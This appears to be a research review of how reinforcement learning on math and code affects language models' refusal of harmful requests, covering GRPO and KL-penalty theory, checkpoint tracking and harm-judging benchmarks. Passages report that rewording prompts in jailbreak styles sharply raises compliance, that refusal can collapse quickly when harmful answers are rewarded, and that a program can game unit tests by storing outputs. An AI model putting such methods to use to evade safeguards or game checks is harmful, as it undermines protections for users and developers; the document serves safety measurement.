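# Tracking refusal of harmful requests during reinforcement learning on math and code

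## Refusal, checkpoints and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Developers deliberately train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to turn down some requests, a behaviour known as refusal. For example, if a user asks for working instructions to make a nerve agent, the model normally replies that it cannot help. Many developers then train the same model further on math and programming problems using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and the model is rewarded for correct ones. This training is meant to improve reasoning, but it adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine all its responses, so it can also change how the model responds to the nerve-agent request.

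The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The harmful-compliance rate is the share for which a judge, usually another model, decides that the reply gives real help. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a reply can also be muddled, evasive or useless.

### Where refusal comes from

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses, which raises the probability of each token in those responses. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, to teach the model to favour the better one. Direct preference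 optimization (DPO) is a common method for this. RLVR usually comes last.

The OLMo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI releases the checkpoint from the end of each stage. For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 2.2 million supervised examples, about 260,000 preference pairs and about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

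Models mostly learn to refuse from supervised examples. Developers mix harmful prompts, each paired with a polite refusal, into the ordinary training data, and the model learns to imitate the refusals. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, making these examples roughly 5% of the training data is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Results from the OLMo 3 releases are consistent with this. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7B models on harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Their judge rated 39.0% of the base model's final answers unsafe, compared with 3.0% after Instruct's supervised stage.

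Training between that stage and RLVR also affects refusal. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave 1-billion-parameter models supervised training that included refusals, then ran DPO on general preference data. Their comparison model's refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points during DPO alone. Because a model can lose some of its refusal before RLVR, the effect of RLVR should be measured against the start model, the exact set of weights from which the RLVR run begins.

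Researchers sometimes run RLVR directly on a base model, skipping the supervised and preference stages. The OLMo 3 family includes several such variants, called RL-Zero. A base model has had no refusal training, so if its harmful-compliance rate changes during RLVR, we can learn something about how math training affects such a model, but little about whether safety training survives.

### One step of training, on a math problem and on a code problem

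Suppose the training prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 126. The model writes several answers, say eight, which differ because it picks tokens with some randomness. Each answer contains some reasoning and ends with a number, which a program compares with the stored solution, 42. Three of the eight are right and receive a reward of 1, and the other five receive 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights a little, so that the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the three correct ones and less likely to produce answers like the other five. (Algorithms differ mainly in how they determine whether an answer did better than expected.) The process then repeats with the next prompt. When an answer has several equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, the checker can be a symbolic algebra package, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

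For code, the prompt might ask for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The model writes several candidate programs. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a sequence in which the checker then executes each program and examines the output. Here it runs them against unit tests, which are short inputs with known correct outputs. A program that sorts the list and takes the second-to-last entry passes on 3, 1, 2 but fails on 5, 5, 4, where it returns 5 instead of 4, so it gets a reward of 0. A program that removes duplicates before sorting passes both tests and gets 1. The method's weakness is that the reward is only as good as the tests, so a program that merely stored the right outputs for those two lists would also get 1.

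In the formulation of Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, training tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ start model)

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the start model, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The OLMo 3 developers dropped the penalty.

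The prompts in these two examples are arithmetic and programming exercises, and the reward depends on a numerical answer or test results, not on whether the model refuses harmful requests. In plain math and code training, any change in refusal is therefore a side effect. It is worth checking whether this holds for a given run, because some developers add other terms to the reward, including one for declining appropriately when the model does not know the answer.

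A real run can repeat the step many thousands of times. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes a run with 7,473 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It sampled eight answers per step for 40,000 steps, or 320,000 answers in total. A run that samples a thousand answers per step reaches the same total in 320 steps, so step counts from different runs are not directly comparable. For a later run, the researchers used the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from step 5,000 rather than the finished model, because they wanted a model that already wrote orderly reasoning but still made many mathematical errors.

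### What a series of checkpoints adds

Researchers can study a side effect with little compute by testing only the starting and final models and subtracting their scores. A change for the worse is usually called erosion, meaning a rise in the harmful-compliance rate or, as Lu and colleagues define it, a drop in the refusal rate. This comparison is enough for many purposes, but it doesn't show how the model changed during training.

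Suppose two hypothetical runs of 2,000 steps both start at 5% harmful compliance and end at 20%. In the first, the rate jumps to 20% within 200 steps and stays there. In the second, it climbs steadily throughout. Testing only before and after training gives the same result for both. But if the developer doubled the number of steps, the first run would probably stay near 20%, while the second would end near 35% if the rate kept climbing at the same pace. Stopping early would help in the second run, but it would do almost nothing in the first unless the developer stopped within a few dozen steps.

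In the OLMo 3 results, whether reinforcement learning appears to make the model more or less safe depends on which earlier checkpoint one uses as the baseline. The Instruct model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench rose very slightly over all the training that followed supervised fine-tuning, from 3.0% to 3.9%. Latif and colleagues also tested the model after the preference stage, just before reinforcement learning, and found a higher rate than at either of those points, so reinforcement learning itself lowered the rate.

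Lu and colleagues come closest to plotting refusal through a run of purely mathematical training. They took two versions of a 1B model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were generic web text for one and text about safety for the other. Both went through the same supervised stage, after which they were nearly indistinguishable on refusal, general ability and instruction following. The researchers then trained both with GRPO, a popular RLVR algorithm, to find the greatest common divisor of two integers up to 1,000, and tracked accuracy and refusal throughout. Accuracy rose along overlapping curves, to 59.4% and 58.7%. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 in the safety-text model, averaged over three sets of harmful requests and three random seeds. On a second task, Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target,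 refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points respectively.

This is fairly strong evidence that math rewards alone can reduce refusal, at least in that setting. It also shows that a starting model's refusal rate is a poor predictor of how well its refusal will hold up, which complicates comparisons between different models. The setting is unusual, though, because Lu and colleagues branched off after only about 49 billion tokens of pretraining, about 1% of what the finished OLMo 2 1B model received. When they repeated the DPO version of the experiment from the finished model, the protective effect of the safety text nearly disappeared. They counted as a refusal any response with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" in its first 300 characters. A trained classifier agreed with that count on 97–99% of completions from the supervised and DPO models, so the crude method probably doesn't explain the results,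 but the model's short pretraining might.

With a series of checkpoints, rather than just the two endpoints, researchers can measure how fast the harmful-compliance rate changes, whether most of the change happens early in the run, and whether the rate reaches a plateau, meaning a stretch over which it changes by less than a margin fixed in advance. Without that margin, almost any noisy curve can be called flat. Researchers can also compare runs to see whether larger models retain refusal better than smaller ones, whether the choice among algorithms such as GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE++ matters, and whether longer training raises the harmful-compliance rate further or leaves it flat. These questions depend on each other. If a 7B and a 32B model differ after 1,000 steps, the difference could be lasting, or the larger model could be changing in the same way but more slowly. No published experiment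 appears to track refusal at close intervals through a math-only or code-only run while also varying model size, algorithm and run length, so the answers have to come from partial evidence.

### The dispute over side effects

Researchers disagree about whether there is much of a side effect to track. Those who are worried usually cite a position paper by Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. It describes an "RLVR tax", a set of unwanted changes that accompany better math scores: models admit ignorance less often, their confidence matches their accuracy less closely, they follow instructions less faithfully, and their longer written reasoning gives attackers more to exploit and exposes more private information. This is a weaker claim than that RLVR damages safety, because Tu and colleagues call the tax "neither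 inevitable nor unique to RLVR" and add that similar patterns appear after supervised training on reasoning examples and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Their main target is inflated claims about reasoning, and most of the data they collected themselves, rather than cited, concern those claims. They re-ran published math models under matched conditions. One 1.5B model with a reported score of 46.7% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, scored 30.9% in their run. They also tested whether models had memorized benchmarks by showing them the first 80% of a problem and checking whether they could complete and answer it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 58% of the problems in an older set and for none in the 2025 AIME.

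The experiment that sounds closest to refusal used factual questions. A 32B Qwen model left 2,492 unanswered, and a reasoning model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning left 63. Tu and colleagues describe this as a fall in "refusal rates", where refusing means saying "I don't know". A model could stop doing that entirely and still decline to help with a nerve agent. The comparison also supports their caveat, because a third 32B model, which had only supervised training on reasoning examples, left 76 unanswered. Each model was about 17% accurate on the questions they all attempted.

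For evidence on safety itself, they rely on other people's work, including tests by Cisco researchers of DeepSeek and other reasoning models and an assessment of DeepSeek-R1 by Zhou and colleagues. Those researchers tested finished models. A finished reasoning model has usually been through several kinds of training since its base version, so a high rate of successful attacks does not show which stage was responsible. The proposed mechanism is that longer reasoning exposes more surface to attack. Tu and colleagues report that a 7B Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, a form of supervised training, used around 8,900 tokens per math problem, while its base model used around 1,000. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero, which went from the same base straight to reinforcement learning, used around 900. If length creates the exposure, then in this model family the exposure came from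 the imitation training, and RLVR by itself added none.

By contrast, Cho and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR on math or code and found no overall rise in harmful answers. They did not test intermediate checkpoints.

That seems to conflict with the 6 to 18 point drops in refusal in Lu and colleagues' arithmetic runs. Part of the conflict may come from what each group measured. Cho and colleagues used classifiers that look for harmful content, on 7B and 32B models. Lu and colleagues counted refusals, on a 1B model early in its training, and such a model can stop refusing without being able to give a harmful answer. In their DPO runs, the safety-text model kept about 8 points more refusal than the web-text model, but a harm classifier showed at most a weak difference between the two.

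## How math and code rewards could change answers to harmful requests

Cho and colleagues found no overall rise in harmful answers, and they also offer a theory of why refusal should survive math and code training. The theory identifies the quantities that matter, but its conclusion depends mostly on its assumptions. This is easier to see once we know how a training algorithm uses a batch of graded answers to change a model's weights.

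### The objective and the KL penalty

Written out more fully, the objective is

J = E[ f(x, y) ] − β × E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

Here x is a training prompt, y is an answer to x from the current model π, f is the 0/1 reward, and π_ref is the starting model. Both averages are over the training prompts, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) writes the penalty the same way. This averaging matters because the training set contains math and code problems and no harmful requests.

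For one prompt, the KL divergence is the log of the ratio of the current model's probability to the start model's at each token, summed over the tokens in an answer and averaged over the current model's answers. In practice, the software estimates it from the few answers it has sampled. If the current model gives a token probability 0.8 and the start model gave it 0.5, the log ratio is +0.47. If the probabilities are swapped, it is −0.47, so a small sample can give a negative estimate even though the true divergence is never negative. GRPO code usually uses a different formula, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives as r − log r − 1, where r is the start model's probability divided by the current model's. This formula gives 0.10 in the first case and 0.13 in the second.

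The weight β sets how much the KL penalty counts relative to the reward for correct answers. One extra unit of KL lowers the objective as much as a drop of 10 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer when β = 0.1, and as much as a drop of 0.1 percentage points when β = 0.001.

Most algorithms also limit how far a single update can go, through clipping. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) includes clipping in its full GRPO objective. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio between its new probability and its probability under the model that wrote the answer. Raising this ratio above 1 + ε for a good answer, or lowering it below 1 − ε for a bad one, does not improve the objective further, where ε is often 0.2. Clipping limits change from the model one step earlier, whereas the KL penalty discourages change from the start model. A run with clipping and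 no KL penalty can therefore still move far from the start model over many updates.

### Scoring eight answers with GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE++

The three algorithms differ in how they compute the advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than expected. A positive advantage raises the probability of the answer's tokens, and a negative one lowers it.

In the earlier greatest-common-divisor example, three of eight answers were correct. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) computes the mean (0.375) and standard deviation (0.484) from those eight rewards alone, then subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77, and every token in an answer gets that answer's value. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that for 0/1 rewards these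 values depend only on the success rate p. A correct answer gets √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). If only one answer in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so GRPO weights rare successes most heavily and, by symmetry, rare failures.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from the text so far. A token's advantage is the sum of the changes in the critic's prediction from that token on, usually with later changes discounted. Without discounting, the sum equals the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token. If the critic predicts 0.4 after the prompt, the first token's advantage is +0.6 in a correct answer and −0.4 in a wrong one. If the prediction has dropped to 0.1 midway through a wrong answer, the next token's advantage is only −0.1. PPO can therefore penalize some tokens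 in a wrong answer more than others, but it requires training and storing another large network.

Like GRPO, *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has no critic, but it normalizes rewards over the whole batch instead of each prompt's group of answers. A batch typically holds a thousand or more answers to many prompts. If half the batch is correct, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every correct answer gets +1 and every wrong one −1, whatever the prompt. A variant for reasoning tasks subtracts the group's mean first and then divides by the batch's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.4, then in a group with three correct answers and five wrong ones, each correct answer gets +1.56 and each wrong one −0.94.

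The algorithms differ most clearly when all the rewards in a group are the same. The numbers below leave out the KL penalty and use illustrative critic predictions of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1 for the three prompts.

| Algorithm | 3 of 8 correct | All 8 correct | All 8 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.29 / −0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | +0.6 / −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| REINFORCE++, half the batch correct | +1 / −1 | +1 | −1 |
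| REINFORCE++ with group mean, batch deviation 0.4 | +1.56 / −0.94 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt that the model always solves or never solves, because all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero.) With 0/1 rewards and eight answers, GRPO's advantages can't exceed 2.65, but with graded rewards they can become very large when a group's rewards are nearly equal, as Hu and colleagues warn. When all eight answers are wrong, plain REINFORCE++ still pushes their probabilities down. Over many samples this uniform push cancels out because probabilities must add up to one, but with eight samples it doesn't cancel exactly, so the weights still change.

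The algorithms also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes standard training on human feedback, in which PPO subtracts β × KL from the reward, so the penalty passes through the critic and the advantage. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss instead. Plain REINFORCE++ subtracts it from the reward, while the group-mean variant adds it to the loss, as does the modified REINFORCE++ that *Logic-RL* (2025) describes. When the penalty is in the loss, a group of eight correct answers still changes the model, because the reward term is zero but the penalty pulls the model back toward its starting point.

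The penalty's placement also changes its strength. GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation, but not the penalty. For 0/1 rewards that deviation is at most 0.5, so GRPO with a given β behaves like the plain objective with a β at most half as large.

### How the optimal policy reweights paths

Cho and colleagues study a drastically simplified language model. For a prompt x, each response follows one of a finite number of paths r, such as "decline politely" or "set up an equation and solve it". Each path has a fixed chance g(r) of earning the reward and a fixed chance s(r) of being safe. Training changes only how often the model takes each path.

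Let p(r) be the start model's probability of taking path r. For a single prompt, training looks for new probabilities q(r) that maximize

Σ q(r) g(r) − β Σ q(r) log( q(r) / p(r) )

Define a weight w(r) = exp( g(r)/β ), and let E[w] be its average over the start model's paths. Now consider the candidate

q*(r) = p(r) w(r) / E[w]

Substituting it into the objective and rearranging gives β log E[w] − β KL(q ‖ q*). The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals q*. So q* is the best policy, which means training multiplies each path's old probability by exp(g/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

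The effect on safety follows in two lines. The new average safety is E[s w] / E[w]. Subtracting the old average, E[s], gives

change in safety = ( E[s w] − E[s] E[w] ) / E[w] = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

with all averages taken over the start model. Cho and colleagues present this as an upper bound on the size of the change. But no step in the derivation is an inequality, and their own appendix proof ends with the equality. The exact form is more useful because it keeps the sign. Safety falls when the paths that earn reward are, on average, the less safe ones.

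Suppose the start model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. Refusing never earns the reward (g = 0), and complying earns it a fifth of the time (g = 0.2). Refusal has s = 1 and w = 1, and compliance has s = 0 and w = exp(0.2/β). At β = 0.1 the weight for compliance is 7.39, so E[w] = 0.9 + 0.739 = 1.639, and the new refusal probability is 0.9 / 1.639 = 0.55. The covariance formula gives the same result. Cov(s, w) = 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.639 = −0.575, and dividing by 1.639 gives a change of −0.35, from 0.9 to 0.55.

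| β | Weight on complying | Refusal at the optimum | Change | Chi-squared bound on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.88 | −0.02 | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 0.55 | −0.35 | 1.17 |
| 0.001 | about 7 × 10⁸⁶ | almost 0 | −0.90 | 3.0 |

The last column is the worst-case guarantee that Cho and colleagues derive for prompts where safety and reward are related. It is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared distance of q*/p from 1. Safety lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot change by more than 1, and a bound of 1.17 does not rule out any possible change. The bound is looser than necessary because the proof replaces s by its largest possible value. Using the standard deviation of s instead (0.3 here) gives 0.3 × 1.17 = 0.35, which equals the actual change in this two-path case. Even this tighter bound requires knowing how far the trained model has moved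 on harmful prompts, which is most of what one wants to find out.

Most real runs use values of β near the bottom of the table. Mroueh used 0.1. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.001 for language models on grade-school math, and Cho and colleagues apparently used 0.001 for their 32B model and 0.0001 for their 7B models. With penalties this small, even a modest reward for complying would eliminate refusal at the optimum. The formula predicts that refusal is preserved only if reward and safety are unrelated, so that their covariance is zero. Cho and colleagues assume this separately, arguing that a well-designed reward is zero outside the target task.

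### What happens on prompts that no checker grades

The condition does hold in a way, because no checker in a plain math run ever grades a reply to a harmful request. So g is zero on every path, every weight is 1, and the formula gives no change. The g of 0.2 in the example above comes from a reward that math training does not contain.

The objective averages over training prompts, so a model that always refuses to explain nerve agents and a model that never does get the same score if they answer the math problems equally well. The KL penalty doesn't favour keeping refusal either, because it also averages over math prompts. The result relies on solving for each prompt separately, as if the model kept an independent table of probabilities for each one. An actual model has one set of weights, so an update that makes it better at divisor problems also slightly shifts its replies to everything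 else. Any erosion of refusal from math training has to come through these shared weights, which the theorem doesn't account for.

Refusals of the training prompts themselves could affect how a model answers harmful requests. For example, if a word problem asks about the concentration of a poison, refusing scores 0 and attempting an answer sometimes scores 1, so the reweighting argument applies as written and refusal of that prompt falls. Because the weights are shared, refusal of harmful requests might also fall somewhat. This is conjecture, and the effect is probably small with grade-school math, which chat models rarely refuse. It seems more likely with code exercises about security.

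There is only indirect evidence that training on one task changes a model's behavior on others through shared weights. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without the KL penalty in models that read images as well as text. Without the penalty, the models learned the reasoning tasks faster but did consistently worse on general benchmarks, so training on the reasoning tasks must have affected other tasks. The result also shows that the penalty helps on prompts other than those it is computed on, so it may protect refusal somewhat even when training includes no harmful prompts. *APO* did not measure refusal.

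Math training may also change answers to harmful requests by changing the style of a model's replies. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained on math with GRPO. Over 16 attempts at a competition problem, the base model wrote an average of 15.6 different openings (counting the first 300 characters). The trained model wrote 3.2, nearly always some form of "Alright, I have this problem". The two models' preferred next tokens differed at only about 4% of positions, yet forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain in accuracy. Refusals tend to be recognizable from their first few words. If math training teaches a model to open every reply by starting on the task, it might open replies to harmful requests the same way and then go on to comply. This remains a hypothesis, because Zhang and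 colleagues tested only math problems and started from a model with no refusal training. Comparing two checkpoints on a few harmful prompts would test it.

Many recipes also drop the KL penalty that the theory depends on. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used open training system, removed it on the grounds that long written reasoning has to move far from the initial model anyway. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero in both the reward and the loss, though that recipe also rewards safe answers. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the path with the highest chance of reward, and nothing keeps the model close to its starting point on prompts that no one grades. The penalty can also stabilize training. In small from-scratch experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* found that GRPO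 without any KL term got worse as training went on. The penalty in those experiments kept the model close to a recent snapshot of itself rather than to the initial model, which helps stability but would not stop slow drift.

Real runs also don't reach the optimum. At the optimum with β = 0.001, a path whose chance of success is two percentage points below the best one keeps a relative weight of exp(−20), or about two in a billion. Trained models are far less selective. Cho and colleagues deliberately stopped their runs early, and one of their 7B models fell from 91.4% to 90.4% on grade-school math problems after training, which suggests it had not maximized its reward. A theorem about the optimum can't explain why refusal survived a run that ended far from it.

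The formula doesn't include model size, training length or the choice of algorithm. Cho and colleagues found that their measurements hardly differed between GRPO and REINFORCE++ or between 7B and 32B models, and they take this as confirmation. But the two algorithms don't share an optimum in general, because GRPO's normalization changes the effective β, as Mroueh's analysis shows. They may also drift from the starting model at different speeds. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 20,000 general prompts, the KL divergence from the starting model rose quickly with GRPO and stayed much lower with REINFORCE++, though the benchmark scores were nearly the same (46.8 and 46.7). Hu and colleagues invented one of the two algorithms, and they trained against a learned reward model, so their result is weak evidence about math rewards. Still, it is a reason to expect that the choice of algorithm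 could matter during training, even where the theory predicts the same final result.

### Should refusal level off when reward does?

Mroueh's analysis adds the step-by-step view that a theorem about the optimum lacks. He treats GRPO as a sequence of rounds. In each round the model moves to the best policy given the advantages from the previous round, with the KL penalty always measured from the start model. Let p₀ be the start model's success rate on a prompt. After round n the odds of success are

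pₙ / (1 − pₙ) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × exp( 1 / (β × σ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward in the previous round, √(p(1−p)), with a small constant added under the root. This is the reweighting rule of Cho and colleagues with β multiplied by σ.

With β = 1, a prompt that starts at three correct in eight (0.375) rises to a success rate of 0.83, 0.89, 0.94, 0.97 and then above 0.99 in successive rounds. The fixed point, where the rate stops changing from one round to the next, is higher than p₀ unless the start model never solves the prompt, in which case the rate stays at zero. Reward therefore levels off as prompts reach their fixed points, which are often close to 1.

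Mroueh's analysis leaves out clipping and assumes that each round finds the exact optimum. He tested it by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school math problems with β = 0.1. With that β, one exact round should raise the success rate to nearly 100% on any prompt with a reasonable starting chance of success. Average success over all prompts instead rose from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the data. Part of the shortfall comes from prompts that started at zero and stayed there, as predicted. Success on some other prompts climbed quickly to 100%, and on some it oscillated. The analysis seems to predict the direction of change and the success rates where prompts settle roughly correctly, but to greatly overestimate the speed.

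When Zhang and colleagues trained their Qwen3-4B model, about three quarters of the improvement in training accuracy came in the first 50 steps, roughly a tenth of the run. Each step used 128 prompts with eight answers each, or 1,024 answers. Accuracy rose from 0.07 at the first step to 0.41 at step 50, settled between 0.50 and 0.54 after about 150 steps, and was 0.503 at step 460, the checkpoint they kept. Not all of the improvement came from better mathematics, because the share of answers with no valid final answer also fell from 41% to 3%. The median answer grew from 521 tokens to 3,917. A run that starts from a chat model would presumably have less of this early gain, because a chat model can already finish an answer in the requested form.

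Refusal may level off at the same point, though this doesn't necessarily follow. The best argument for it is based on how GRPO treats groups whose answers all get the same reward. As more prompts become ones the model always or never solves, fewer groups carry any reward signal, so training changes the weights less, and any side effect on refusal should weaken too. If so, the compliance curve would bend somewhere in the first 150 steps of a run like this one and then stay nearly flat. Checkpoints saved only every few hundred steps would miss the bend.

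Groups can still mix right and wrong answers after average accuracy levels off. On 120 competition problems outside the training set, Zhang and colleagues' finished model was right in 19% of single attempts and solved 40% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so it solved many problems only some of the time. If the training prompts show a similar pattern, mixed groups keep producing updates at the plateau, and those updates can keep changing refusal while gains on some prompts offset losses on others. In the *APO* comparison, the model trained without a penalty did better at first on a visual math benchmark, then began to decline. Its developers attributed the decline to the widening gap from the reference model.

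With a KL penalty, the refusal rate could rise again after falling. Once the reward stops improving, the penalty is the only steady pressure left on the model, and it pulls the model back toward the starting model, which refused harmful requests. How much refusal would return is unknown, because the penalty is applied on math prompts and affects answers to harmful requests only through the shared weights.

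Lu and colleagues' two arithmetic models had overlapping accuracy curves, but their refusal declined differently. This is the strongest reason to doubt that refusal simply follows reward, so a flat reward curve can't replace testing on harmful prompts at each checkpoint.

Cao (2025) found in *Fight Fire with Fire* that refusal can collapse within 50 steps when training rewards harmful answers. Math and code runs commonly last several times as long, so if refusal barely changes during one, this is more likely because the reward affects refusal only weakly than because the run was too short.

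## How harmful compliance is measured and compared across checkpoints

Researchers measure a checkpoint's harmful compliance by sending it harmful prompts and having a judge label the replies. Several choices in this procedure can change the result as much as a whole run of math training does. Comparing checkpoints is harder still, because their results can also differ by chance or because of a small change in the test.

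### From a harmful prompt to a label

Researchers usually take the prompts from a public benchmark. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) has 510 harmful tasks, some of which come with extra context, such as a voter's profile for a tailored disinformation email. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) provides 313 prompts that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, and whose answers can be checked. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi et al., 2024) has ten prompts for each of 44 topics. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025), an industry benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, covers 12 hazard categories.

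| Benchmark | Prompts | What counts as harmful help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 text, 110 with images | A clear attempt at the task, even if the content is wrong | Yes or no |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | A reply that is specific and convincing | Score from 0 to 1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | Substantial content that directly helps | Yes or no |
| AILuminate | 1,200 in the public demonstration set | A violation of the benchmark's written standard | Five grades, Poor to Excellent |

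AILuminate's grades are too coarse for tracking a training run, since a model can get steadily worse without its grade changing. The yes/no labels used to calculate the grades are more useful.

The mix of prompts affects the measured compliance rate. SORRY-Bench includes requests for legal advice, which most models answer, so a compliance rate of a few percent does not necessarily mean that safety training has failed. The wording of the prompts affects the rate even more. When Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench prompts in 20 styles, one small chat model (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) helped with 13.1% of the original requests but 91.5% of those rewritten in the most effective style, a form of misrepresentation. Some styles encode the request in a cipher, and a low compliance rate on those prompts may only mean that the model couldn't decode them. If math or code training made the model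 better at decoding, harmful compliance on those prompts could rise with no change in its willingness to help.

A checkpoint can look better when it is tested with the chat template it was trained with. Testing software wraps each prompt in this template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends and may add a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Latif and colleagues used GRPO to train VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests, and kept a safety system prompt in place during training. With that prompt, the average reward on validation questions rose from about 0.85 at step 50 to 0.91 at step 150. Without it, the step-150 model gave unsafe output 15.2% of the time on test prompts, compared with 15.4% for the starting model. The test also used different questions and sampling settings, so the template may not fully explain why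 the validation gains didn't carry over.

The model then writes a reply using either greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, or sampling, which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. A temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. For one OLMo 3 checkpoint, Latif and colleagues found that the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% at temperatures up to 1.0 and reached 8.3% at 1.3. At 1.6, SORRY-Bench's own judge found no harmful help because the output had degenerated, so an unsafe rate of zero does not always mean that the model refused.

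Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the model may write shifted the measured success of attacks by up to 30% when they counted refusal phrases. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens, which suits short chat replies, but a reasoning model may write 512 tokens before it starts its answer. The judge then reads the prompt and the reply and labels the pair.

### Refusal keywords, graded scores and yes/no judges

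The judge that needs the least compute is a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Its results are reproducible, but they depend only on the reply's wording. If the model writes "I must remind you that this is illegal" and then supplies the phishing email, a keyword search may count a refusal. If it writes "Sure, here is your email" followed by nothing useful, the search counts compliance. Xie and colleagues instead count substantial help as fulfillment, even after a disclaimer, and an empty promise as a refusal.

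Souly and colleagues score replies on a scale. A language model first decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A phishing email's ratings of 3 for specificity and 4 for persuasiveness become 0.5 and 0.75, which average to a score of 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that is not at all specific or persuasive.

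To test judges against human ratings, Souly and colleagues gave 1,361 replies to five labelers and took the median rating. The replies came from four models under 17 jailbreaks, which are ways of disguising a request so that the model doesn't refuse it.

| Judge | Average overstatement of harm | Average size of error | Agreement on the ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
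| HarmBench yes/no classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The keyword search overstated harm by almost half the scale and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT, the judge that did best here, but an independent comparison agrees reasonably well. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges on 400 human-labeled replies. StrongREJECT matched the human label 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. A newer method, JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions, reached 92.3%, though on replies its own developers collected. Keyword searches probably work better on plain requests than on jailbreaks, which often produce rambling text that neither refuses nor helps. On plain requests, Lu and colleagues' phrase count agreed closely with a trained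 classifier.

Keyword rates and judge rates can also move in opposite directions. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, tested a 7B DeepSeek-R1 model on the JailbreakBench prompts with and without SafeInfer, a method that adjusts the model's output toward safety. With SafeInfer, the model's keyword refusal rate fell from 52% to 24%, but the share of replies that the Llama Guard 3 classifier labeled safe rose from 53% to 66%. The share that Llama Guard 4 labeled safe stayed at 73%.

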